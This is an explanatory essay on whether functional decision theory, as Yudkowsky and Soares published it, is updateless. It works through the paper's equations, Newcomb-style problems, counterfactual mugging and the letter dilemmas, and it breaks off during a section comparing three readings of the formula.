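# Whether functional decision theory, as published, is an updateless theory

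## What does it mean for a decision theory to be updateless?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They advise an agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output that would lead to the best result. Followers of older theories instead compare the physical acts open to them.

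The word "updateless" comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in 2009 on the online forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong's article on UDT, an agent should make the decision that she would have liked to commit to beforehand. A decision theory is updateless if an agent who follows it compares her options using probabilities that she has not narrowed to fit what she has seen, and updateful if she narrows them first. Later writers often class FDT as updateless, but whether the published theory is updateless depends on how it tells an agent to use her observations.

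### Expected utility and conditioning

Nearly every theory in this debate has the agent maximize expected utility. She lists the possible outcomes of an option, gives each a number for how much she wants it (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares, who count utility in dollars throughout, write the sum as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

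Here a is an action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and x is whatever the agent has observed by the time she decides. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if she did a after seeing x. The formula leaves open what the hooked arrow means. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses a placeholder in the same position, which can be filled in to give either evidential or causal decision theory.

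Conditioning is the standard way to take account of an observation. The agent discards every possibility in which she would not have seen what she saw, and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1 again. Suppose a forecaster announces rain on 40 days out of 100. It rains on 30 of those 40 days and on 6 of the other 60. Before hearing the forecast, the agent should give rain a probability of 36%. Once she hears "rain", she rules out the other 60 days, and the probability rises to 75%.

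Now suppose she is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Leaving it has an expected value of 2.5 after a forecast of rain and 9 after a forecast of dry weather, so she carries the umbrella if she hears "rain" and otherwise leaves it.

She could have decided what to do before hearing the forecast by choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two forecasts and two actions, there are four policies. Averaged over all hundred days, always carrying is worth 5, never carrying 6.4, carrying only when the forecast is dry 4, and carrying only when the forecast is rain 7.4. The best policy consists of the same two actions that she would have picked one at a time after conditioning on the forecast. What she would do on hearing "rain"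 has no effect on the days when she hears "dry", so she can choose the action for each forecast separately.

In *Updateless decision theories*, a short reference entry from 2016, Yudkowsky defines updateless theories as those in which the agent maximizes over policies instead of updating her beliefs on what she senses and then selecting an action. He notes that the two procedures yield the same policy in normal problems. They can yield different policies when something on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another, as when somebody predicts her.

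His definition joins two things that are worth keeping apart. An agent might hold on to her original probabilities and still choose only one action, the one for the observation she has actually made. On hearing "rain" she would compare carrying with leaving over all hundred days, taking the dry-forecast days as they come. Carrying then scores 2 plus some amount, and leaving scores 1 plus the same amount. She has selected an action and not a policy, yet she has not conditioned on anything. (The difference between these two ways of not conditioning is what separates versions 1.0 and 1.1 of UDT.)

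riceissa's LessWrong post *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019) lists action or policy selection and updatelessness as separate dimensions, and remarks that "updateless" seems to have several meanings in use. The post defines the term by notation. A theory is updateful if its expected utility formula conditions on "OBS = x", meaning that the agent has observed x, and updateless if it does not. This test is easy to apply as long as an author writes the formula the same way throughout.

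### Three theories on Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, is the usual example of a case where the main decision theories disagree. An agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in box B if he predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

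Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they would be evidence for. The agent reads the hooked arrow as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act. Box B is 99% likely to be full given that she one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. It is 1% likely to be full given that she two-boxes, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, and she one-boxes. The calculation requires her to give both acts some probability beforehand, since she can't condition on an event to which she assigns probability zero.

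Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the contrast, the probabilities of outcomes depend on the options causally and not merely evidentially. Yudkowsky and Soares model this with a graph in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A simplified version for Newcomb's problem has two chains:

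Predisposition → Act → Outcome

Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Outcome

An intervention, written do(Act = one-box), sets one variable directly and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. When the agent sets Act to "one-box", she recomputes Outcome but leaves Predisposition, Prediction and Box B unchanged, because no arrow leads to them from Act. If she conditioned on one-boxing instead, it would be evidence about her predisposition, and through it about the prediction and the box. Under the intervention, the probability that box B is full is the same value p whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, for any p. So the CDT agent two-boxes, and since the predictor can follow this reasoning too, she usually leaves with $1,000.

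FDT rests on a third kind of dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares introduce with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other, because both displays depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They treat causal dependence as a special case, so a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays depends on it both causally and subjunctively. Coincidence does not count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

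A good predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so he is related to her as one calculator is to the other. An FDT agent therefore imagines the output of her decision function changing, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it. In the graph, a node for the function's output replaces Predisposition, and the agent intervenes on that node instead of on Act. The change then affects the prediction and the contents of box B as well as her act. The expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT, so she one-boxes.

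That agreement hides a difference, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, so an agent who follows the simple version of EDT refrains. But the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so its presence does not subjunctively depend on the choice, and the FDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does. The example is weak, as they admit, because it needs an agent who does not know her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. It is still the quickest way to see that FDT takes account of some correlations that CDT ignores, but not all of those that EDT uses.

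Subjunctive dependence raises a problem that causal dependence does not. A function's output is logically necessary, so an agent who imagines a different output is imagining something as impossible as a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This suggests that such reasoning is possible, but it does not provide rules for doing it.

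### Two separate questions

A decision theory thus has to settle what kind of dependence between choice and outcome counts, and whether the agent compares her options before or after conditioning on what she has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats these as two axes, with three positions on the first and two on the second, giving six possible theories. The grid below uses these axes. Its entry for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's earlier theory, follows riceissa.

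| Dependence that counts | Agent conditions on the observation first | Agent does not condition |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| Evidential | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| Subjunctive | TDT | FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues class it |

Whether a theory is updateless doesn't settle how it evaluates options, for example causally or evidentially, and the reverse is also true. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the agent sees nothing that bears on the contents of box B before she chooses, so she has nothing to update on, but CDT and EDT still disagree. Comparing policies at an earlier moment doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes this point with a predictor whose forecast rests on facts fixed at the agent's birth. After her birth, a commitment to one-box would have no causal effect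 on the forecast, so the best policy is still to two-box by causal standards but to one-box by evidential standards.

MacDermott and colleagues' updateless version of CDT does one-box, but it differs in where the agent intervenes. In their graphs she sets her decision rule, and the prediction is causally downstream of that rule. An agent who intervenes there one-boxes even when the box is opaque and she has seen nothing, so a refusal to condition cannot be the whole explanation. "Updateless" describes which probabilities an agent uses, but does not by itself fix which variable she imagines changing or the date of that change.

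TDT and UDT 1.0 both select single actions and, in riceissa's comparison, share the same kind of dependence, yet TDT conditions on the observation and UDT 1.0 does not, and they give different answers on at least one problem. An agent can also choose whole policies and still update. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents who act many times and condition on everything they have seen so far. Evaluating the next action and evaluating the whole future policy give two distinct theories if evidential dependence counts, but the two coincide if causal dependence counts, because intervening on later actions brings no extra evidence.

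The usual argument for not updating on what one knows starts from commitments. LessWrong's article on UDT compares an updateful agent to a person who plans in the evening to get up early and then silences the alarm in the morning. Before making an observation, such an agent would pay to bind herself to one act, and afterwards she prefers another. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004, about a different family of cases, that this is no fault in standard decision theory, because even rational agents can be exploited in certain situations if they cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle behind that defence. Even writers sympathetic to updatelessness grant the objection that acting updatelessly means, by definition, doing something that is, to a first approximation, "bad by one's current lights", as *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* puts it.

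### Two test problems

Testing how a theory handles observations requires a problem in which the agent sees something relevant before she chooses. The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if he predicts that the agent will leave box A behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

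With two possible observations (full and empty) and two acts, the agent again has four policies. The wording of the rule matters because the predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting only what she would do on seeing it full. He is fallible, so a full box does not prove that she will one-box.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, anyone who accepts subjunctive dependence has to say that the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice, even though she can already see them. The Alignment Forum post *operationalizing fdt* explains that causal decision theorists never faced this oddity because an act's causal effects lie in the future, so no agent has observed them by the time she acts. Subjunctive effects may lie in the past, and she may already have observed them. When she imagines her function giving a different output, she therefore has to decide whether to hold fixed what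 she has seen. She could forget only the observations that depend on her choice. This is much less than being updateless, but in the transparent Newcomb problem it removes the one observation that matters, so she chooses the same way there as an agent who refuses to condition on any observation.

Counterfactual mugging does separate them. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in a LessWrong post, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being who predicts people reliably, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You knew nothing of the game until after the toss, so you could not commit in advance, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asks readers to suppose that the coin is deterministic, so that they can't take comfort in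 a parallel world where it landed heads.

In this problem the agent observes that the coin landed tails. The coin does not depend on her choice, since paying neither causes tails nor is evidence for it, and the coin does not compute her decision function. An agent who forgets only what depends on her choice therefore still knows that the coin landed tails. She could receive the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, which conditioning on tails rules out, so the $10,000 can enter her calculation only if she has not conditioned.

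The test is cleaner but still imperfect, because the prize on heads depends on the choice through Omega's prediction. To a causal decision theorist, it matters whether that dependence is causal. LessWrong's article on UDT treats the prediction as a copy of the agent that Omega makes at some moment. A CDT agent who could commit herself before that moment would regard the copy as an effect of her commitment, but one who could commit only after the copying, and before learning how the coin fell, would not.

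## What does the 2017 paper tell an agent to do with its observations?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, EDT and CDT agents condition on what they have seen. FDT agents do not update their probabilities on an observation and use it only to work out which decision they are making. The paper's numbered equations follow this division, but some of its prose and one of its unnumbered formulas do not.

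### The four equations

Equation (1) is the expected utility formula that all three theories share:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)  (1)

The action a comes from a finite set and the outcomes o from a countable one. The observation x is the whole history of what the agent has seen. The utility function U is bounded, which keeps the sum finite. A semicolon precedes x, instead of the vertical bar that marks conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the term as the probability of o "in the hypothetical scenario where the action a is executed after receiving observations x", and each theory needs a rule for how the agent constructs that scenario.

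In the 2017 paper, an agent keeps a model of the world, M. For each available action, she alters M to get a "hypothetical", which represents how the world would look if she took that action. She then takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility. She builds hypotheticals from her beliefs in order to choose, but they are not beliefs themselves, and the paper compares them to notes on scratch paper. The decision theories in the paper differ in what they put into M and in how they turn M into hypotheticals.

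For EDT, the rule is

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)  (2)

P is the agent's probability distribution, E is the expected value under P, and V is the utility of the outcome. OBS and ACT are variables in her model for what she observes and what she does, and "argmax over a" picks the action that maximizes the expression after it. An EDT agent conditions on everything to the right of the bar, so she treats her observation and her act alike.

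For CDT, it is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)  (3)

G is a graph of causes and effects. The agent still conditions on OBS = x, but she intervenes on her act.

For FDT, it is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))  (4)

G now covers every kind of subjunctive dependence. The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation, with different meanings. On the left it is the action that the theory recommends. On the right it names the decision node, a variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of her decision function given P, G and x. The paper underlines the symbols in the variable's name to show that the agent fills in their values. If x is "full", the variable is FDT(P, G, full), and if x is "empty", it is a different variable, FDT(P, G, empty).

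Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can contain a variable named after itself without being circular. They say the agent can include the variable without knowing its value, and that a 1938 theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. The model also has variables for the outputs of other functions.

Equations (2) and (3) have OBS = x to the right of the conditioning bar, but equation (4) does not. By riceissa's notational test, equation (4) is therefore updateless.

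The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the paper's two other formulas for FDT also leave the condition out. The first, just before (4), uses a "true" operator, which would update P to represent a world where a given logical sentence holds. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define such an operator in general, so they supply the graph G and use do instead. The second, in a footnote, is an evidential version in which the agent conditions on the output of her decision function. In all three formulas, x occurs only inside the name of the decision node.

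The 2017 paper compares equations (3) and (4) and lists two differences between CDT and FDT. First, CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, while FDT intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. Second, CDT conditions on an observation, while "FDT responds to observation by changing which node it intervenes upon".

### One decision node for each observation

To apply the equations, Yudkowsky and Soares follow three imaginary agents: Eve, who uses equation (2), Carl, who uses (3), and Fiona, who uses (4). In the transparent Newcomb problem, Fiona's graph has one decision node for a full box and another for an empty one:

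FDT(P, G, full) → Prediction → Box B → Outcome

FDT(P, G, full), FDT(P, G, empty), Prediction → Act → Outcome

The predictor forecasts only what Fiona would do on seeing a full box, so Prediction depends on the "full" node and not on the "empty" one. It also depends on whether his forecast is right, which it is 99% of the time. Act depends on both nodes and on Prediction, because Prediction determines whether Fiona sees a full or an empty box, and the node for what she sees determines what she does.

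Suppose Fiona sees the million. She first sets the "full" node to "one-box". In this hypothetical, an accurate predictor fills the box, and she takes it alone. An inaccurate predictor leaves it empty, and she does whatever the "empty" node gives, which her intervention has not changed. Next she sets the "full" node to "two-box". Now an accurate predictor leaves the box empty, so in most of this hypothetical she sees an empty box and the "full" node does not control her act. When she compares the two hypotheticals, one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

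If she had seen an empty box, she would have selected the "empty" node instead. No arrow leads from that node to Prediction, so imagining a different choice there cannot put money in the box. When the box is empty, two-boxing earns her $1,000 and one-boxing earns nothing. Otherwise the node makes no difference, so she takes both boxes.

Fiona therefore acts differently when she sees different boxes, without conditioning on what she sees. In ordinary decisions, the method gives the same result as conditioning. An FDT agent who hears a forecast of rain would vary only her "rain" node, and she would carry an umbrella just as Eve and Carl would.

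The Alignment Forum post *conditioning on conditionals* describes a difficulty for an EDT agent who neither updates on her observations nor chooses whole policies. She wants to condition on taking a certain action given her observation, but not on the observation itself, and it is not obvious what that condition should look like. FDT avoids the problem because the "full" node has an output whether or not Fiona ever sees a full box.

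Somebody has to supply the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody yet has a satisfactory method for working it out. One unsettled question, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold fixed its output for another. Fiona assumes that she may when she reasons about the full box, since she keeps the value of the "empty" node fixed while she varies the "full" one.

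### Passages that support an updateless reading

In explaining how Fiona treats the transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Fiona does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution." They add that when she imagines two-boxing, she imagines a scenario in which she would probably see an empty box, even though she has just seen a full one. An agent who had conditioned on the full box and kept that fact fixed could not imagine that scenario.

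*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) includes a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 each to her and to the agent, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. When the program runs, it sends the agent a letter. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, and Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, both pay, since $1,000 is the smaller loss once the letter has come, so the blackmailer can safely target them. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, refuses. When she considers refusing, she imagines that the blackmailer predicted the refusal and never ran the program.

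Yudkowsky and Soares then raise the objection that Fiona should update on having seen the letter. They reply that she does respond to the evidence, by changing where in her graph she intervenes. Without a letter she would have intervened on another node, FDT(P, G, ∅), where ∅ stands for having received nothing. They also consider a blackmailer who occasionally errs. If the errors are rare enough, Fiona refuses even while holding the letter and knowing that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. They accept that this may mean "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". An agent who updated on the letter would have no reason to accept that loss.

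Another letter problem from Soares and Fallenstein shows the same pattern in a case where CDT and FDT agree. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns the truth and sends her a letter if and only if she either has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and will not pay. Carl and Fiona both refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. But suppose both their houses are infested, and someone asks what would have happened if they had paid. Fiona answers that she would never have received the letter, while Carl answers that he would still have received it and lost another $1,000.

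*New paper*, the theory's announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, explains Fiona's calculation in this case. After receiving the letter, she considers a house with termites and a house without them under each choice. If she would refuse to pay, a letter comes only if the house has termites. If she would pay, it comes only if the house has none. She also counts the cases in which no letter comes, as equation (4) requires, although conditioning on the letter would exclude them.

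In the termite case, Fiona still knows that the letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares say that her beliefs about the actual world are similar to Carl's, and that the difference lies in their hypotheticals. She uses her knowledge of the letter to find the right node, but not to weigh her options. Anyone who objects that FDT agents deny what they see has therefore misread the theory, but could still object that the agents ought to act on it.

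Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT agents never expect information to harm them, which would be hard to defend if FDT conditioned on observations in the usual way. An EDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem would pay for a blindfold, because she expects to two-box if she sees the money and expects the predictor to know it. Fiona, the FDT agent, doesn't need a blindfold, which they explain as a side effect of her always acting as she would have precommitted to act.

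### Passages that leave room for updating

The forum post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* calls it "a little unclear whether FDT is totally updateless", because x is an input to the paper's equation (1) for all three theories, but P is not conditioned on x in (4). The writer then assumes that FDT is updateless.

The presence of x in (1) is weak evidence that FDT updates on x. Equation (1) leaves the hypothetical undefined, and an FDT agent can read P(a ↪ o; x) as the probability of o under do(FDT(P, G, x) = a). That gives (4), where x appears only in the name of the node. The verbal explanation of (1) fits this reading less well, because it describes the agent as performing a after observing x, whereas Fiona's hypothetical for two-boxing on a full box consists mostly of cases in which she never observes a full box. Equation (1) suits CDT and EDT, which hold the observation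 fixed while the agent varies her act, and the verbal explanation carries over from them.

The description of the world-model M is more awkward. Yudkowsky and Soares say M might be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far", and if Fiona built her hypotheticals from such a model, she would be conditioning on her observations after all. However, that passage covers agents following any of the three theories, and the updated distribution is one of several options it lists. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT itself, they treat M and x as separate inputs, and Fiona would not need x again if M already contained it.

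They also have a slogan: FDT is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. Taken literally, it tells the reader to start from equation (3), replace the causal graph with a wider one and the act with the decision function's output, and change nothing else. The result would be

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a), OBS = x)

which still conditions on the observation. MIRI likewise presents FDT as a modification of CDT that relies on a wider class of dependencies, and mentions no other change. Later in the section that contains the equations, Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT differs from CDT "only" in the constraints it places on an agent's thoughts about what would happen if she took different actions or made different observations. The last few words let the second difference back in. The slogan itself comes two sections before the equations, and a reader who stopped there would take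 FDT for an updateful theory with an unusual graph.

The most puzzling passage is a formula. Having said that Fiona does not condition, and having described her graph, they say that on seeing the full box she looks for the action a that maximizes the following, as the 2018 revision of the paper prints it:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, full) = a, OBS = full)

This formula contradicts equation (4), which has no OBS term. It also lacks a closing bracket, and its meaning depends on where the bracket belongs. If the bracket goes after "= a", the formula is an instance of the one the slogan suggests, and Fiona conditions on seeing a full box. If it goes at the end, she sets OBS to "full" by intervention, along with the node.

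The calculation that follows fits neither version. It gives the accurate and inaccurate predictions their original weights of 99% and 1%, and it includes the cases in which Fiona sees an empty box and the "empty" node controls her act. If she conditioned on a full box after intervening, those cases would disappear. If she conditioned before intervening, seeing the money would be evidence about whether the predictor had been accurate, and the weights would generally change. If she set OBS to "full" by hand, the "empty" node would never control her act, so the sum could not include her expected behaviour at an empty box, but it does. Equation (4), by contrast, gives the published sum.

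The OBS term is almost certainly a slip. Yudkowsky and Soares add the variable OBS to Eve's and Carl's models for this problem, but in their description of Fiona's graph, Prediction determines which observation she makes. The formulas for Eve and Carl, on the same page, rightly contain OBS = full, and the term may have been carried over from them. The sentence before Fiona's formula and the sum after it both agree with (4), so the formula is poor evidence that they meant Fiona to update. The term still matters to anyone who programs the theory from the printed page, because with the bracket after "= a" and the usual order of operations, Fiona would two-box.

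### What belongs in P and what belongs in x

Equation (4) does not update the probabilities P on the observation x, but the agent must have got P from somewhere. She learned by observation what money is, that predictors exist and that this one has a good record, and all of that is already in P. The equation is updateless about whatever she treats as x, but it does not specify how she arrived at the rest.

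In the worked examples, x covers only what the agent observes after the decision problem starts, and what she already believed is in P. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they leave x out when the agent makes no observations "during a decision problem", and they describe Eve's distribution as her beliefs when she thinks she is facing Newcomb's problem. In the termite case, Fiona has already heard the rumour when the letter arrives. Her nodes are for "letter" and for nothing received, so the rumour is in P.

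In Death in Damascus, another of the paper's examples, P includes even a meeting with Death. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, having already predicted where the man will be. The man may stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting wherever he goes. When Carl faces this problem, he has already met Death and heard the announcement, yet his calculation is written CDT(P, G), with no x for the encounter.

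Yudkowsky and Soares's general statements suggest an earlier boundary between P and x. They define x as an observation history, and when they compare (3) and (4), they describe this history changing from x to y while P stays the same. MIRI describes an agent as a function "from goals and observation histories to actions". Read literally, these statements put everything the agent has ever observed into x, and P is whatever she started with.

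In EDT it doesn't matter whether Monday's news is in P or in x, because an agent who conditions on Monday's news and later on Tuesday's ends up with the same probabilities as one who conditions on both at once. The same holds for CDT as long as nothing the agent has observed is downstream of her act. This may be why the paper doesn't say which observations belong in P and which in x. The difference matters in FDT, because news in P updates the probabilities, while news in x only selects the node to intervene on.

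In counterfactual mugging, equation (4) can give opposite answers depending on whether the agent puts the result of the toss into P or x. Omega tells her the rules of the game and the result in a single speech. If she puts the rules into P and "tails" into x, P still gives heads a probability of one half, so the $10,000 enters her calculation and equation (4) recommends paying the $100. If she puts the whole speech into P, as Carl does with Death's, her probability for tails is 1. No intervention on her decision node can change that, so equation (4) recommends keeping her money.

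A defender of FDT can answer that "tails" belongs in x because the agent's possible observations in this game are heads and tails, just as they are full and empty in the transparent Newcomb problem. That is reasonable, but P then represents the beliefs of someone who knows the rules and has not heard how the coin fell. Nesov's agent knew nothing of the game until after the toss, so she may never have had those beliefs. P would have to be a state of belief that she reconstructs in order to choose, which is odd.

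The boundary also affects which decisions share a node. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. Carl always skips, because one visit won't cause the others. Fiona goes, because she sees no relevant difference between this decision and the next one and concludes that if she goes today she will keep going. By next week, however, she will have made new observations. If they all go into x, next week's node is FDT(P, G, y) and not FDT(P, G, x), and if they go into P, the node's name also changes. Setting today's node then doesn't affect next week's unless the graph connects the two. Fiona's reasoning needs either such a connection or a way to leave irrelevant details out of the inputs, and the paper gives no rule for either. Her case requires the opposite answer to Schwarz's question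 from the transparent boxes, where the two nodes had to vary separately.

### From what standpoint would she have precommitted?

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the practical advantage of their theory by saying that "FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act". An agent makes a precommitment at a particular time, based on what it knows then, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies that time.

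Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would commit themselves to one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem if they had advance notice that they would face it. An agent with advance notice knows the rules but hasn't yet seen the boxes, which is the state that P describes in Fiona's calculation. The date of the commitment also matters for Carl, but Fiona's standpoint depends only on what she takes as known.

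A difficulty arises when the agent learns something relevant before she hears of the problem. Suppose that Omega tosses the coin on Monday, publicly announces that it landed tails, and explains to the agent what it was for only on Tuesday. If P is her state of belief when she first faces the problem, as in the worked examples, it already includes tails, and she refuses to pay, as she would have precommitted to do on Tuesday morning. But if she had been told of the whole arrangement on Sunday, she would have bound herself to pay.

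Yudkowsky and Soares object that a CDT agent would choose to change her decision theory for future problems while keeping it for those already under way, and they regard a theory that recommends its own replacement as a poor candidate for the correct one. An FDT agent who updates P on each day's news would be in a similar position, because on Sunday she would want her Tuesday self to calculate with Sunday's probabilities. To keep the claim that FDT agents do not need precommitment, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to put everything relevant in x and use the P the agent had before she learned any of it. Their general definition of x allows this, but their examples do not do it, and they never say how far back P should go.

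### The second formulation

In all four numbered equations, the agent chooses an action. But footnote 7, on the paper's first description of how to compare actions, says that in the authors' preferred version of FDT "agents actually iterate over policies (mappings from observations to actions) rather than actions". The footnote adds that this "makes a difference in certain multi-agent dilemmas", but not in any that the paper discusses.

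Footnote 16, attached to the discussion of the blackmail letter, describes the preferred version in slightly more detail. The agent intervenes on a node written FDT(−), with a dash where the inputs would be, and chooses a policy, which she then applies to her inputs to find out what to do. She consults her observation only after comparing policies, so she does not even need it to pick a node. The authors say they set this version aside to keep the exposition simple.

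Soares had already worked with policy selection. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which he wrote with Fallenstein, discusses it and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights into decision theory. The footnotes to the 2017 paper offer a second formulation of FDT, which they state in words but not as an equation.

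## Which verdicts change if the agent conditions on what it sees?

Equation (4) has no term for the observation, but the paper's account of the world-model and one of its displayed formulas allow for an FDT agent who updates. In five of the paper's nine dilemmas, she chooses the same act whether or not she updates. In the other four (Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and the two letter problems), her choice can depend on how she uses what she sees. Three of those four are the only dilemmas in the paper where FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT, so updating could change much of what is new in the theory's advice.

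### Three places for the observation

Let x be what the agent has seen, and let N be her decision node for it, FDT(P, G, x). She could score an action a in any of these ways:

A: E(V | do(N = a))

B: E(V | do(N = a), OBS = x)

C: Eₓ(V | do(N = a)), where Eₓ is the expected value under P after she has conditioned it on OBS = x

Reading A is equation (4). The agent sets N to a, recomputes everything that depends on N, and averages over all possibilities, including those in which she sees something other than x.

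Under reading B, she sets N and recomputes in the same way, but then discards every possibility in which she does not see x. Under the usual rules for the do operator, a formula has this meaning when it contains both an intervention and a condition, as equation (3) does for CDT.

Under reading C, the agent conditions before she intervenes. She first updates P on x, from which she may learn something about the predictor, the coin or the termites. She then sets N and recomputes everything downstream of it with the revised probabilities. The observation may itself be downstream, so she can learn from seeing a full box and then imagine that the box would have been empty. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised the do operator, evaluates counterfactuals in the same order. Reading C also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that the model M might be a distribution the agent has already updated.

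A CDT agent gets the same answer whether she conditions on her observation before or after intervening on her act, because the causal graph has no arrow from her act back to anything she has already seen. An FDT agent's decision node can be upstream of a predictor's forecast, which is in turn upstream of her observation. In those cases, setting the node changes what she would have seen, so the order matters.

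Splitting A's expected value according to whether x occurs shows where A and B can disagree:

E(V | do(N = a)) = P(x | do(N = a)) · E(V | do(N = a), x) + P(not x | do(N = a)) · E(V | do(N = a), not x)

Reading B keeps only E(V | do(N = a), x). The two readings can therefore rank actions differently only if the choice of a changes how likely she is to see x or what happens when she doesn't. In the umbrella example, the choice does neither.

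Yudkowsky and Soares work out A's sums for the transparent Newcomb problem and for blackmail with an erring blackmailer. The sums below for B and C, and A's sums for the termite letter and counterfactual mugging, are not in their paper but come from applying the three formulas to the same kind of graph.

### The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the transparent Newcomb problem, x is a full box and N is the node for what Fiona does on seeing one. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. On reading A she weighs an accurate prediction against an inaccurate one:

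One-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing comes out ahead by at least $979,000, whatever q is. These are the paper's sums, except that it prints the total for two-boxing as "$110,00 + q · $990". The first term should be $10,010. Moving the misplaced comma would give $11,000, but that is the full total for an agent who is certain to take both boxes when B is empty, so it already includes the $990. The error doesn't change the verdict. MacDermott and colleagues, who let the agent take the $1,000 when there is no million, put the expected winnings at $990,010 for an agent committed to one-boxing on a full box and $11,000 for a CDT or EDT agent, which matches the sums above when q is 1.

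If Fiona intervenes first and then conditions on what she sees, as on reading B, she rules out every case in which she would have seen an empty box. If she sets N to "one-box", only the case with an accurate prediction remains, and if she sets it to "two-box", only the case with an inaccurate one does. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she two-boxes. Schwarz calls this the rational choice because it guarantees her $1,000 more. The paper's misprinted formula for this case can be read as B, but the arithmetic below it follows reading A.

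The predictor can foresee B's reasoning, so an agent who follows B usually finds the box empty and averages $11,000. If she wore a blindfold and the predictor knew it, she would in effect face the opaque version of the problem, one-box, and expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. So the paper's claim that FDT agents never expect information to harm them is false of an agent who follows B.

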